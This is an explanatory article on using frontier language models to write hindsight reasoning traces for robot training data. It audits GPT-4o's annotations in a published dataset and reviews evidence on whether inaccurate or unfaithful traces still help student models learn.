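# Using a Frontier Language Model to Write Reasoning Traces for Robot Training Data

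## Why robot data lacks reasoning and how a language model supplies it

Many robots learn by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task, or a planning program solves the task in a simulator, and a computer stores the camera images and commands. Each recorded attempt is a *trajectory*, a sequence of observations and actions, usually paired with an instruction such as "put a clean plate on the table". A model trained on many trajectories learns to output the next action from the instruction and the latest image.

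These records show what the robot did but not why. Developers have therefore begun to add the reasons afterwards by passing each recorded step to a large model, the *annotator*. It writes a *reasoning trace*, a short text that may describe the scene, judge what has happened so far (a *reflection*) and set out a plan. Developers then train a second, usually smaller model, the *student*, on the traces and actions together, and the student then acts in a simulator or on a robot. The annotator did not choose the recorded actions, so its explanations may be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much checking they need.

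### What a plain trajectory leaves out

An invented record for the instruction above holds nine images and nine actions: find a plate, pick it up, find a sink, put the plate down, turn on the tap, turn off the tap, pick up the plate, find a table, put the plate down. A human reader infers at once that the plate was dirty and needed washing. But the word "dirty" appears nowhere in the record, and a student could just as well learn that plates go to the sink, which is a bad rule when the plate is already clean. If "pick up the plate" appeared twice in a row, the reader could not tell whether the first grasp had slipped.

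*ERA* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) calls such records raw trajectory data and attributes their lack of reasoning to the difficulty and cost of annotation. Popular datasets such as ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks, typically contain action sequences without detailed reasoning. The reasons may also never have existed in words. Someone operating a gripper by hand corrects its position by a centimetre without forming a sentence about it, and a planning program chooses actions by running a search. Whoever writes the trace later is therefore reconstructing or inventing the reasoning.

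### The models and how they learn

The annotator is normally a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The student may be a smaller VLM or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM trained further to produce robot actions. One simple way to represent actions as text is to divide each range of movement into bins and give each bin its own token, so that the model can write a movement as a short string.

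Actions can be high-level or low-level. A high-level action has a meaning in ordinary language, such as "find a hand towel", and the simulator or another program breaks it down into many small motions. A low-level action goes straight to the robot. For the arm in *ERA*, it is a list of seven numbers: three for the shift in position, three for the rotation, and one to open or close the gripper. Low-level actions need more precise traces. "The plate is on the left" is enough to justify "pick up the plate", but it hardly helps choose how many centimetres to move.

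In *embodied chain-of-thought*, the student writes reasoning text about the scene, the task and the movement before it outputs the action. A general language model will often reason step by step when prompted, but *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports that robot models usually will not and have to be trained to do it. Developers therefore need reasoning traces, which they typically generate by running a set of large pre-trained models over existing trajectories.

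The training itself has two common forms. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the student to reproduce a given output token by token. Write x for everything the student receives, z for the trace, a for the action and π for the probabilities the student assigns. For one example, training then lowers the quantity

−log π(z | x) − log π(a | x, z).

The first term shrinks as the student gets better at copying the trace z, and the second shrinks as it gets better at producing the recorded action given that trace. Neither term measures whether z is true, so training treats false sentences the same as true ones.

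*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains the student on its own attempts, making the choices that led to reward more likely. Usually, the reward is 1 when the scene satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Unless developers add a separate reward for the text, RL corrects a bad trace only where the trace leads to a bad action.

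Using a large model to run the robot directly is expensive and slow, but small models without special training have done far worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues cite figures from early 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0% of the tasks in a simulated household benchmark and a seven-billion-parameter open model completed 4.7%. Both models are now old, but the gap explains why so much of this work tries to move knowledge from a large model into a small one.

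### Writing the reason after the action

The usual procedure is *hindsight annotation*: the annotator writes the reason for an action that it already has in front of it. Let L be the instruction, I the current image and h the history of earlier steps. The annotator, with its own probabilities q, samples

z ~ q(z | L, I, h, a),

whereas the student, once it is running, has to work in the other order:

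z ~ π(z | L, I, h), and then a ~ π(a | L, I, h, z).

The annotator receives the action as input, but the student does not. *ERA*, for example, gave GPT-4o the instruction, the current image, the earlier actions and the action it had to explain.

Including the robot's action in the prompt can lead the annotator to make up a reason that fits it. A fluent model can plausibly justify almost any action, including a slip or a pointless detour. If the developers hid the action and asked the annotator what to do next, a different answer would at least be a sign that something was wrong in the record or in the annotator's reading of the image.

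The demonstrator's knowledge also leaks into the reasoning trace through the recorded action. Suppose a kitchen has four closed drawers, and a demonstrator who knows the kitchen opens the third and takes out a knife. An annotator that receives "open the third drawer" may write that the knife is probably in the third drawer, although nothing in the image supports this. A student trained on many such steps learns to name a drawer confidently in kitchens it has no information about.

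Conditioning on the action can, in principle, still produce the right traces. By Bayes' rule, p(z | x, a) is proportional to p(z | x) · p(a | x, z), so an ideal annotator would choose among the thoughts z that a reasoner might have in situation x and favour those that lead to action a. Averaged over the actions that reasoner takes, the traces would have the distribution the student needs, p(z | x). But this holds only if the annotator's text follows the thoughts of a reasoner whose thoughts drive its actions, and prompting a model to explain a step does not guarantee that.

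The technique is older than its use in robotics. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model with six billion parameters write rationales for questions and kept those that ended in the correct answer. For the questions it got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt and asked for a rationale again, a step they called rationalization. They deleted this hint before training the model on the results, so the examples read as if the model had reasoned without it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, the trained model answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 68.8% without rationalization and 60.0% when trained on answers alone. On grade-school mathematics, rationalization made little difference (10.7% with it, 10.1% without).

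Reasons written backwards from a known answer can teach a model something, but *STaR* reports that they can also be poor. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left examples of hints in the training data, and the model learned that the final answer always matched the hint. Asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, it argued that people wait for flights at airports but concluded that he was at the train station. In a random sample of rationalizations from before any training, the model sometimes just listed properties the answer must have and declared that the correct answer had them, which "resembles template-matching more than reasoning". The filter could not catch such cases because it checked only the final answer. Robot annotation of the kind described here lacks even that filter, because the recorded action enters the training example regardless of the trace.

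Paying people to write the reasons does not reliably produce good ones. In the human-written explanations that Zelikman and colleagues used for comparison, the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appeared more than 400 times, misspelling included, to explain many different answers.

Mu and colleagues applied machine-written reasoning to physical tasks in *EmbodiedGPT* (2023). They paired first-person videos of people's everyday activities with generated sequences of sub-goals and trained a model to plan from them. A year later, the embodied chain-of-thought method attached generated reasoning to individual steps of robot demonstrations.

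### True, useful, faithful

Three questions about a trace are easy to confuse: whether it is true of the world, whether it helps to choose the right action, and whether it is *faithful*. Zelikman and colleagues, following earlier work, explain faithfulness as accurately representing the reasoning process behind a model's prediction.

A student might take every plate to the sink because nearly all its training examples did, yet write "The plate is dirty, so I am taking it to the sink." If the plate is dirty, the first half of the sentence is true, but the sentence as a whole is unfaithful because the student would have taken a clean plate there too. The sentence can also be false but useful. If the instruction is to rinse the plate and the plate is already clean, a student that writes this still goes to the right place.

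With annotations, it is also unclear whose decision process the trace should be faithful to. The demonstrator chose the recorded action and the student will choose future ones, but the annotator does neither. When the annotator writes a trace, it can at best make a good guess about the demonstrator's process, and the student has not yet been trained. Faithfulness to the student becomes a question only once the student writes its own traces and acts on them or fails to. Zelikman and colleagues thought faithfulness "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure even for a model that had learned from its own rationales, because the model could settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards.

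The usefulness of reasoning traces is much easier to measure, and traces can help even a robot that writes no reasoning when it acts. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues trained one robot policy with *reasoning dropout*, in which only some training examples include the trace, and then had it act without writing any reasoning. It succeeded in around 90% of trials on LIBERO-90, a simulated manipulation benchmark. That was about as often as a policy that wrote out its reasoning, and clearly more often than one trained without traces. On a real robot, the policy that wrote out its reasoning still did better, but it ran at roughly a third of the speed. In simulation, the traces must have helped during training, by shaping what the model picks out in an image. A good success rate after training on traces is therefore weak evidence that the traces a robot displays explain what it does.

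### Which claims anyone can check

A single trace usually mixes several kinds of claim, and a developer can test some much more fully than others. A claim is *grounded* if it comes from a record of the world or has passed a check against one.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What to check it against | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | "The plate is left of the sink." | Simulator state, robot pose, or a person looking at the image | Whatever the camera or simulator does not cover |
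| History | "I have already rinsed the plate." | The execution log | Outcomes, if the log stores only commands |
| Cause of a failure | "The grasp slipped because I came in too high." | A rerun with a lower approach | Nearly everything, if nobody can repeat the attempt |
| Plan | "Next I will carry it to the table." | The later actions, or a trial run of the plan | Whether the demonstrator had this plan |
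| Motive | "I am going to the sink because the plate is dirty." | The dirt | The "because" |

Reflections are harder to check because a single sentence can draw on several rows of the table. "The last grasp failed, because I came in too high, so I will try again lower" draws on three, and a developer who confirms the failed grasp in the log has confirmed only the first clause. Even that check requires the log to record outcomes, because a list of commands shows that the robot tried to pick up the plate but not whether it succeeded.

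### Where robot models stand in late 2026

Part of the original case for training a student has weakened, because frontier models can now direct robots without robot-specific training. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) describes the common design as a VLM that plans, a VLA that turns plans into commands and a controller that moves the body. It drops the VLA and has a frontier VLM call a library of ready-made skills instead. A humanoid robot using this system tidied a kitchen it had not been in before.

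Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test in simulation. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes in each of ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most played a melody on a toy piano, but only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the machine. These results suggest that planning is becoming easy to get from a general model, while handling awkward objects still requires something more, possibly a trained policy.

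Google DeepMind gives the two jobs to separate models. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what the company calls its most capable VLA. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them in assembly order. One model tracked the workflow while the new VLA moved the arms and hands, and together they reached a 96% success rate. The company did not disclose the number of trials, so it is hard to know how reliable that figure is. Google DeepMind (2025) had advertised that an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, "thinks before taking action and shows its process". A robot's maker now offers stated reasons to users as part of the product, so whether those reasons are faithful has some practical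 importance.

There are broadly three views on how much checking the annotations need. One is to annotate as much data as possible and let later training, especially on the student's own attempts, correct the errors. Another is to train on no trace until someone has compared it with a record of the world. The third is to keep a trace only if it makes the recorded action easier to predict. Few authors hold any of these views strictly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues let GPT-4o describe the scene for household planning, but for arm control, where its descriptions were often inaccurate, they generated them from the simulator's own data.

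## What GPT-4o wrote in one published dataset

In the appendix to *ERA*, Chen and colleagues print a handful of annotated examples in full, along with the robot's actions, nearly all of the simulator's feedback and the prompt given to GPT-4o. Readers can therefore compare the written reasons with what happened. A handful of examples can show which kinds of error occur, but not how common they are. Chen and colleagues presumably included the examples to illustrate the format, so they may be better or worse than the rest of the dataset.

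### The format and the prompt

Each trace has three parts: a description of the current image, a reflection meant to catch errors in the history, and a plan of the remaining steps.

The household set contains 913 trajectories with 8,834 steps, a little under ten steps each. Annotation raised the average output per step from 74.0 to 159.8 tokens. The number of steps stayed the same, so anyone who rejected a bad trace must have replaced it rather than dropped the step. The arm-control set shrank from 4,249 steps to 4,023. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop, and they do not describe any filter on the text, either in the paper or on their project website.

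The short prompt has slots for the task, a multi-step plan, the number of actions the robot has already carried out and the next action. GPT-4o must "follow the multi-step plan" and return a new description, reflection and plan. The wording also presents the existing plan as GPT-4o's own, and the prompt contains no instruction to check whether the next action makes sense.

The prompt also has no slot for the simulator's feedback, although the record contains a message after each action and the student will receive these messages when it acts. Unless the plan text mentioned a failure, GPT-4o had to write a reflection on past errors without being told which actions had failed.

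### The plate and the spoon

The longest example is a ten-step attempt at the instruction "Set plate with a spoon in it on the kitchen table". The demonstrator here was another model. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that supplied the raw record, lets a model plan several actions at once. The model describes the image, reflects on the history and writes a plan, then repeats these steps if an action fails.

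The raw record of the plate task fits this design. It has full traces at step 1 and at step 5, which comes just after a failure. The other eight steps have only a stock sentence about the robot being in the middle of its plan, and GPT-4o replaced those sentences. The traces at steps 1 and 5 are identical before and after annotation, and Chen and colleagues do not name the model that wrote them.

| Step | Action and result | Author of the trace | In the robot's hand, by the log | Where the trace puts that object |
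|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a plate | Demonstrator | Nothing | |
| 2 | Pick up the plate | GPT-4o | Nothing | |
| 3 | Find a spoon | GPT-4o | Plate | On the counter, though the reflection mentions the pick-up |
| 4 | Pick up the spoon (failed) | GPT-4o | Plate | On the counter |
| 5 | Find a dining table | Demonstrator | Plate | In the hand |
| 6 | Put down the object in hand | GPT-4o | Plate | In the hand |
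| 7 | Find a spoon | GPT-4o | Nothing | |
| 8 | Pick up the spoon | GPT-4o | Nothing | |
| 9 | Find a plate | GPT-4o | Spoon | On a tray |
| 10 | Put down the object in hand (result not printed) | GPT-4o | Spoon | On the table, though the reflection mentions the pick-up |

The plan at step 1 has the robot pick up the plate and then the spoon, but Yang and colleagues explain that a robot in this simulator can hold only one object at a time. At step 2, GPT-4o nevertheless wrote that the plan was "still valid". At step 4, it wrote that the spoon was visible on the counter and that the next step was to pick it up. The simulator rejected the action because the robot was holding the plate.

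GPT-4o had enough information to account for the plate, since it had written one step earlier that the robot had picked it up. Its printed prompt omits the rule about holding one object, but the student's prompt includes it, and the later RL stage deducts reward for breaking it. The student's training data therefore contains, at step 4, a fluent argument for breaking a rule in the student's own instructions.

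The best reflection of the ten is at step 5. It lists what the robot had done, explains that the second pick-up failed because the hand was already full, and concludes that the robot has to put the plate down first. This agrees with the simulator's message. But the demonstrator wrote this passage while it was controlling the robot, with the error message in its history and before it chose the next action. At the other steps, GPT-4o was annotating in hindsight.

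Even the plan at step 5 is longer than necessary. In it, the robot puts the plate on the dining table, fetches the spoon and places it on the plate, then picks the plate up and puts it back on the same table. GPT-4o included some version of these extra steps in all five later plans. The recorded attempt stops at step 10, when the robot releases the spoon and the simulator presumably registers success.

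GPT-4o wrote five of the traces for steps at which the robot was holding an object, and in four of them it described the object as being on a nearby surface. This is probably because the camera shows a held object against whatever is behind it. Another example in the appendix has a watering can "being held in front of a floor lamp". A can in that position is easy to mistake for one standing on the floor, and GPT-4o was given only the current image. Yang and colleagues had also relied mainly on single images for the models that controlled the robot, because those models performed poorly when given several past images at once.

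This explanation is an inference. The log shows that the robot was holding a plate at step 3, but the kitchen may contain a second plate, and the sentence about the counter would be true of that one. The same applies to the spoon.

GPT-4o's mistake at step 9 is harder to excuse. By then the robot had put the plate on the kitchen table and picked up the spoon. GPT-4o wrote that the spoon was already on a tray, "which might be the plate", and planned to find that tray on the counter. The recorded action, "find a plate", was correct, but the mistake could matter later because the student carries its latest trace forward as its memory of the task.

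### The star and the gripper

In the arm-control example, the robot has to put a star into a silver container. The simulator supplied the objects' positions, so the descriptions are reliable, but the reflections and plans contain a different error. At step 2, GPT-4o wrote that the robot should lower the gripper and open it. The gripper was already open, and the last number of the recorded action is 0, which closes it. At step 3, GPT-4o wrote that the robot should close the gripper next, but the robot had already gripped the star, and the recorded action lifts the star.

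GPT-4o seems to have lost track of the robot's progress through the plan. The original plan has seven items, but the robot carried it out in five actions, one of which both lowered and closed the gripper. GPT-4o moved on to item two after one action and item three after two, so the written plan lagged behind the robot's movements. It had caught up by step 4, but at step 5 it again began with a movement the robot had just finished.

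A short program could find the error at step 2 without the image by comparing the word "open" with the number 0. Without such a check, the student learns to close the gripper after writing that it will open it.

### The soap and the lamp

GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning for two sets of text exercises about household tasks. In the first set, which has 41,616 exercises, the student names an action missing from a sequence. In the second, which has 6,574, it puts shuffled actions back in order. The outputs average nearly 400 tokens, and the two sets together contain roughly thirteen times as much text as the annotated household trajectories.

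The action sequences come from ALFRED, where a planning program with complete knowledge of the scene generated the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to translate ALFRED's actions into the smaller steps of their own simulator. They ran the results to check the translation, but they don't describe a comparable test of the reasons.

One exercise has the instruction "Place the clean bar soap from the bin into the tub." The robot finds the garbage can, picks up the soap, finds the sink, performs the missing action, turns the tap on and off, finds the soap, picks it up and takes it to the bathtub. GPT-4o's answer, "put down the object in hand", is correct because the soap has to go into the sink before the robot can wash it.

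The explanation is much worse than the answer. According to GPT-4o, the robot probably visits the garbage can to throw away debris or used soap if necessary, but the instruction makes clear that the soap is in the bin. GPT-4o also called it "redundant" to find the soap and pick it up again after the washing, on the grounds that the robot had already picked it up. But in GPT-4o's own answer the robot puts the soap down, so without those two actions it would arrive at the bathtub empty-handed. The two actions are there because the translation rules expand ALFRED's single action for cleaning an object into six smaller ones, and the last two retrieve the object.

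In the other exercise, the instruction is "Relocate the remote from the chair to the lamp." GPT-4o gave the correct order, which is to find an armchair, pick up the remote control, find a floor lamp and turn on the lamp. It explained turning on the lamp as a way to make sure that the lamp works and that the remote is easy to reach. Nothing in the instruction or the sequence supports this explanation. GPT-4o also wrote that the robot would place the remote at the lamp, although the sequence has no action for putting it down.

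The real reason probably lies in how the demonstration was generated. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, generated demonstrations for seven types of task, including one where the robot examines an object in the light of a lamp. *ESCAPE* (2026), which uses the same tasks, gives the example of examining an apple under a lamp. A task of that type would explain why the robot turns on the lamp and never puts the remote down.

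If so, the problem comes partly from the instruction. Shridhar and colleagues paid people to watch a video of each demonstration and write instructions for it. One of them apparently saw a robot carry a remote to a lamp and thought this was the purpose of the task, so GPT-4o was given an action that the instruction did not account for. Other workers then compared three sets of instructions for each demonstration and voted out any that clearly differed from the others. They did not have the video, so they could not catch a mistake that all three writers had made. Chen and colleagues describe no check at all for GPT-4o's text.

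The planning program turned on the lamp because of the type of task, which was one of its settings. GPT-4o would probably have explained the action correctly if the prompt had included that setting.

### Which errors matter for what

The table below applies the three questions from the previous section. "Faithful" here means faithful to the demonstrator, which was a model in the plate and star tasks and a planning program in the soap and lamp tasks.

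| What GPT-4o wrote | True? | Useful for the recorded action? | Faithful to the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, step 2: the plan is still valid | No | Yes, but the plan fails two steps later | Probably, since the demonstrator kept to its plan |
| Plate, step 3: the plate is on the counter | No, unless there are two plates | Makes no difference | Doesn't arise, because it gives no reason |
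| Plate, step 4: the spoon is visible, so pick it up | Probably, but it leaves out the full hand | Yes, and the action fails | Probably |
| Plate, steps 9 and 10: the spoon is on a tray or table | No, unless there are two spoons | Not needed at step 9, at odds with the action at step 10 | Doubtful |
| Star, step 2: open the gripper | No | No, the action closes it | No |
| Soap: visit the bin to throw things away | No | Makes no difference | No |
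| Soap: picking it up again is redundant | No | Not for this answer, and harmful as a general lesson | No |
| Lamp: turn it on to check that it works | Nothing supports it | Yes, it leads to the right order | Probably not |

A check on the final answer would pass the traces for both the soap and the lamp. *STaR* (Zelikman et al.) used this filter, and it has the same weakness here. Step 4 of the plate task has the opposite problem, because the text supports the recorded action and probably matches the demonstrator's thinking, but the action was a mistake. A trace can therefore explain a step well and still be a bad example to copy. The simulator's failure message would have been enough to flag the mistake.

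GPT-4o dates from 2024, which makes it old for an annotator by late 2026. When it controlled the robot directly in Chen and colleagues' comparison, it completed 56.8% of the household tasks and 28.9% of the arm-control tasks. A current model would probably misread fewer images and lose count less often, but the prompt would still have to include which actions had failed and what the planning program was trying to do. It's also unclear how much these errors mattered in practice, because the student model trained on this data completed more tasks than GPT-4o after reinforcement learning.

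## The case for annotating at scale and correcting later

A student model can overtake GPT-4o after training on its flawed traces, which would not surprise developers who annotate first and correct later. Demonstrations are expensive and text is cheap, so describing every step is a better use of money than checking a few. Even a flawed trace names the relevant objects and divides the task into parts, which a list of arm movements does not. If the student then practises, text that leads to failed actions earns less reward and becomes less likely. On this view, the annotator only has to make the student good enough to start improving through practice.

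### What the labels cost

*How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) puts the cost of annotating a million robot clips with one kind of label at about $1,100. The annotator, Qwen3-VL-30B, receives up to ten frames from a clip and returns about 150 tokens. By comparison, one of the annotated datasets, 50,000 clips of people using their hands, took about 1,500 hours to record.

Checking the labels by hand would cost far more than having the model write them. At one minute each, checking a million labels would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. In a simulator, a program can check many claims at almost no cost, but recordings from real robots rarely include the true position of every object, so their labels are harder to check. The cost argument is therefore strongest for real-world data.

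### The 2024 pipeline

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) faced this trade-off when they introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They considered human annotation the gold standard but impractical for datasets with millions of steps. Instead, they ran a chain of existing models over Bridge V2, a public dataset of about 60,000 demonstrations, and annotated more than 2.5 million steps in seven days.

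| Part of the trace | Source |
|---|---|
| Plan, current sub-task and short reasons | Gemini 1.0, a large language model |
| Movement, such as "move left" | The robot's own position readings over the next four steps, matched to one of 729 templates |
| Position of the gripper in the image | Two vision models, OWLv2 and SAM, combined with the robot's recorded 3D positions |
| Names and outlines of objects | A scene description by a seven-billion-parameter VLM, then the object detector Grounding DINO |

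Gemini wrote the parts that look most like reasoning. It did this as hindsight annotation, using the instruction, the scene description and the recorded movements to produce a plan that fitted those movements. Because all of these inputs were text, Gemini could not detect mistakes in the scene description. The pipeline did, however, discard objects that the detector had identified with low confidence.

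The student was OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA. Zawalski and colleagues trained it to write the whole trace before the action, which raised its output from 7 tokens per step to about 350. They then tested it on a real robot arm, mostly with unfamiliar objects, spatial relations and instructions. They ran 314 trials of each policy, split between a familiar camera view and a new one.

| Policy | Familiar view | New view |
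|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA without reasoning, same demonstrations | 44% | 30% |
| The same with plans and sub-tasks only | 48% | 48% |
| The same with the full trace | 66% | 64% |
| RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter model with more robot data | 47% | 48% |

The standard errors are about four points, so the full trace clearly helped. From the familiar view, plans and sub-tasks alone made little or no difference. Much of the gain came only when the trace also included movements, gripper positions and object outlines, which the pipeline took from the robot's sensors and from specialised detectors. The result is good evidence for annotating millions of steps by machine, but weaker evidence for letting a language model write whatever seems plausible. On one task, putting a mushroom in a tall cup, reasoning lowered the success rate from 80% to 30% in the familiar view.

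The traces also let people correct the robot while it was running. On the hardest tasks, where the student had succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the trace to reflect the comment, and the student continued from the new version. Success rose by 48 percentage points, a larger gain than RT-2-X or OpenVLA without reasoning got from the same kind of help.

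Later work used stronger base models and often wrote fewer traces. In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reasons only at key moments, such as the end of a sub-task. It succeeded in 87% of trials on three long kitchen tasks with real robots, 30 percentage points more than its base VLA, π0, trained on the same demonstrations. They did not include the 2024 policy in this comparison, so the two gains cannot be ranked.

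On one task, people judged 81.5% of the automatically chosen reasoning moments correct and 83.3% of the scene descriptions reasonable. A student can evidently learn a lot from data with errors in roughly one label out of six. However, Gemini 2.5 only had to find the moments and describe the scenes. It did not have to invent the reasoning, because the pipeline copied the history and the next step from a plan the researchers had fixed in advance for each task.

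Lin and colleagues also had Gemini write instructions and reasoning for 16,000 computer-generated images of tabletops. Adding these to the training data raised the success rate at finding the requested object in unfamiliar rooms from 8% to 73%, over 40 trials per model. Half of the test objects appeared in the generated images but not in the robot data, so some of this gain came from wider exposure to objects. Still, equally varied robot demonstrations would have been much more expensive to collect.

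### What practice adds

Chen and colleagues tested the second half of the argument, that later practice corrects the errors. Their student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with three billion parameters. They call what it learns before RL an *embodied prior*, and they varied this prior while keeping the RL stage the same. These are the success rates on task types held out of training:

| Training before RL | Household, before RL | Household, after RL | Arm control, before RL | Arm control, after RL |
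|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | | 0% |
| Raw trajectories | 32.0% | 36.0% | 7.3% | 21.9% |
| Annotated trajectories | 37.0% | 49.0% | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| Annotated trajectories plus exercises about the environment | 47.0% | 60.0% | 32.3% | 43.8% |

The household results fit the argument well. RL added 12 points for the student trained on annotated trajectories but only 4 for the one trained on raw trajectories, so the annotations seem to have made RL more productive. In arm control the pattern was reversed, with RL adding 9.4 points after annotated data and 14.6 after raw data. RL made up for some of what the student had not learned from the raw data. On familiar household tasks, annotation made little difference (66.7% against 64.0% after RL).

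The zeros in the first row show that this student needed some preparation, since RL has nothing to reward if the student never does anything useful. But raw trajectories were enough to get it started, so the zeros support using demonstrations, not specifically adding written reasons.

Each domain has about 100 unseen tasks. If each task counts as an independent trial, the gaps of 13 and 13.6 points after RL are each around two standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The raw trajectories also contained some machine-written text, and most of the arm-control gain before RL came from replacing the trajectories' scene descriptions with ones taken from the simulator.

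To see which errors practice can correct, it helps to look at the update. Chen and colleagues treat everything the student writes in one turn, the trace z and the action a, as a single unit. Leaving out the limits that keep each update small, training changes the student in the direction

A · ∇ log π(z, a | x),

where x is the student's input and A, the *advantage*, measures how much better things went after this turn than expected. If A is positive, the whole turn becomes more likely, and if it is negative, the whole turn becomes less likely.

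Suppose the student has learned from the plate example to reach for the spoon while holding the plate. The simulator rejects the action and deducts 0.5 from the reward, so the student becomes less likely to repeat either the action or the reasoning for it. But if the student writes that the plate in its hand is on the counter and then correctly goes to the table, the attempt succeeds, and it becomes more likely to repeat both the false sentence and the correct action.

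The correction also depends on how much the simulator can detect. In the household tasks, Chen and colleagues gave 4 points for success and 1 for each sub-goal, such as a washed apple, and deducted 0.5 for each invalid action. With all three signals, RL raised the best student from 47% to 60% on unseen tasks. Rewarding only success left it at 46%, and sub-goal rewards without penalties brought it to 49%. A real kitchen has no built-in signal for when an apple is clean, so a developer would have to build a way to detect this before expecting the same correction there.

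Chen and colleagues also sorted the student's mistakes on 100 unseen household tasks and 98 unseen arm-control tasks. Perception errors are wrong descriptions of the current state, reasoning errors are wrong conclusions about that state or the history, and planning errors concern future steps. Training on the prior data reduced all three, whereas RL mainly reduced reasoning and planning errors. This suggests that RL could help correct mistakes like GPT-4o's plan to pick up the spoon with a full hand, but may help less with the misplaced plates and spoons, which are perception errors.

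Practice might not improve perception in the household tasks because Chen and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the student fixed during RL. In arm control they trained that part too, and they added a reward for descriptions that matched the simulator's list of objects. Because this added reward checks the text for accuracy, the arm-control results support correcting traces later, but not leaving them unchecked throughout.

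### One annotator for every clip

Kim and colleagues relied on the labels themselves, without such a reward. Their annotator wrote four kinds of label for each clip, covering movement, the scene, the pose of the arm and the reasons for the action. They trained one VLA on each kind and another on the short task instruction alone, then ran 100 trials on each of 17 simulated kitchen tasks.

The extra labels raised average success only slightly, from 44% to 46% with the best single kind, which described movement. But some tasks improved much more. Movement labels raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a small model to write a suitable label for each task from the instruction and the first camera images, and the average reached 49%. Writing all four kinds of label for the 11,000 clips behind these results would cost about $50 at their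 prices, which is a low price even for a five-point gain.

Results on larger datasets were similar. On two groups of tasks in another simulator, a policy trained with labels needed about 62% less computation to match one trained without them, even counting the computation spent writing the labels. On pick-and-place tasks, however, the policy trained without labels did slightly better than all the others.

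Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from a single frozen model and "inherit its biases". This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on scale. If an annotator's mistakes were random, the student would usually see more correct than incorrect descriptions of a given kind of scene, and would learn to prefer the correct ones. A bias doesn't average out. In the plate example, GPT-4o described a held object as being on a nearby surface in four of five traces. If that is typical, more annotation would only reinforce the mistake.

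The prompt for movement labels tells the annotator not to "hallucinate or make up the action", but this instruction can't do much about a misread image. A second annotator would help only where its mistakes differ from the first one's.

### Whether the text has to be true

Some experiments on language models suggest that even many errors may do little harm, because student models learn mainly from the form of the reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems, then repeated the training with solutions that were wrong or deliberately damaged.

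| Solutions used for training | Average over four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Solutions full of false arithmetic taught the model nearly as much as correct ones, as long as the steps followed from one another. Putting sound steps in the wrong order removed the benefit. Differences of two or three points mean little here, since one problem on the smallest test is worth 3.3 points. The table also shows a limit to the claim, since the model tolerated 70% random digits but its performance collapsed when no reliable digits were left.

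This model knew a lot of mathematics before the experiment. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by training models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. The traces were logs from A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each line of a log has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a trace is valid for its maze.

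Training on correct traces worked much better than training on the finished paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each trace described the search of a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on types of maze not in the training data. Even models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. RL increased the number of correct paths without making the traces more valid, and in some cases made them less valid.

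The two studies' results on borrowed text seem to conflict, since steps from other problems ruined the mathematics model but traces from other mazes did no harm. One likely explanation is that a swapped trace is still a coherent search, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one solution. Their model learned to refer to a "Case 2" without any "Case 1". A model trained from scratch may also be less affected by a trace's content than one already trained on the language the trace is written in.

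*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a more general explanation, arguing that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass through the model to the next, and that their English meaning may be a poor guide to this role. If so, a false trace could still help the model that writes it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) likewise warns against reading such text as thought. Its current version disputes a 2026 analysis by a different Kim and colleagues, who found shifting voices in reasoning traces and suggested that these voices explain why the traces work.

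### From mazes to kitchens

Part of this probably carries over to household planning. A student model can learn to describe the scene, review what has happened and plan the next steps even if its training traces contain some nonsense. GPT-4o's remark about throwing debris into the garbage can is like a wrong number in an otherwise orderly solution, because the missing action is correct either way.

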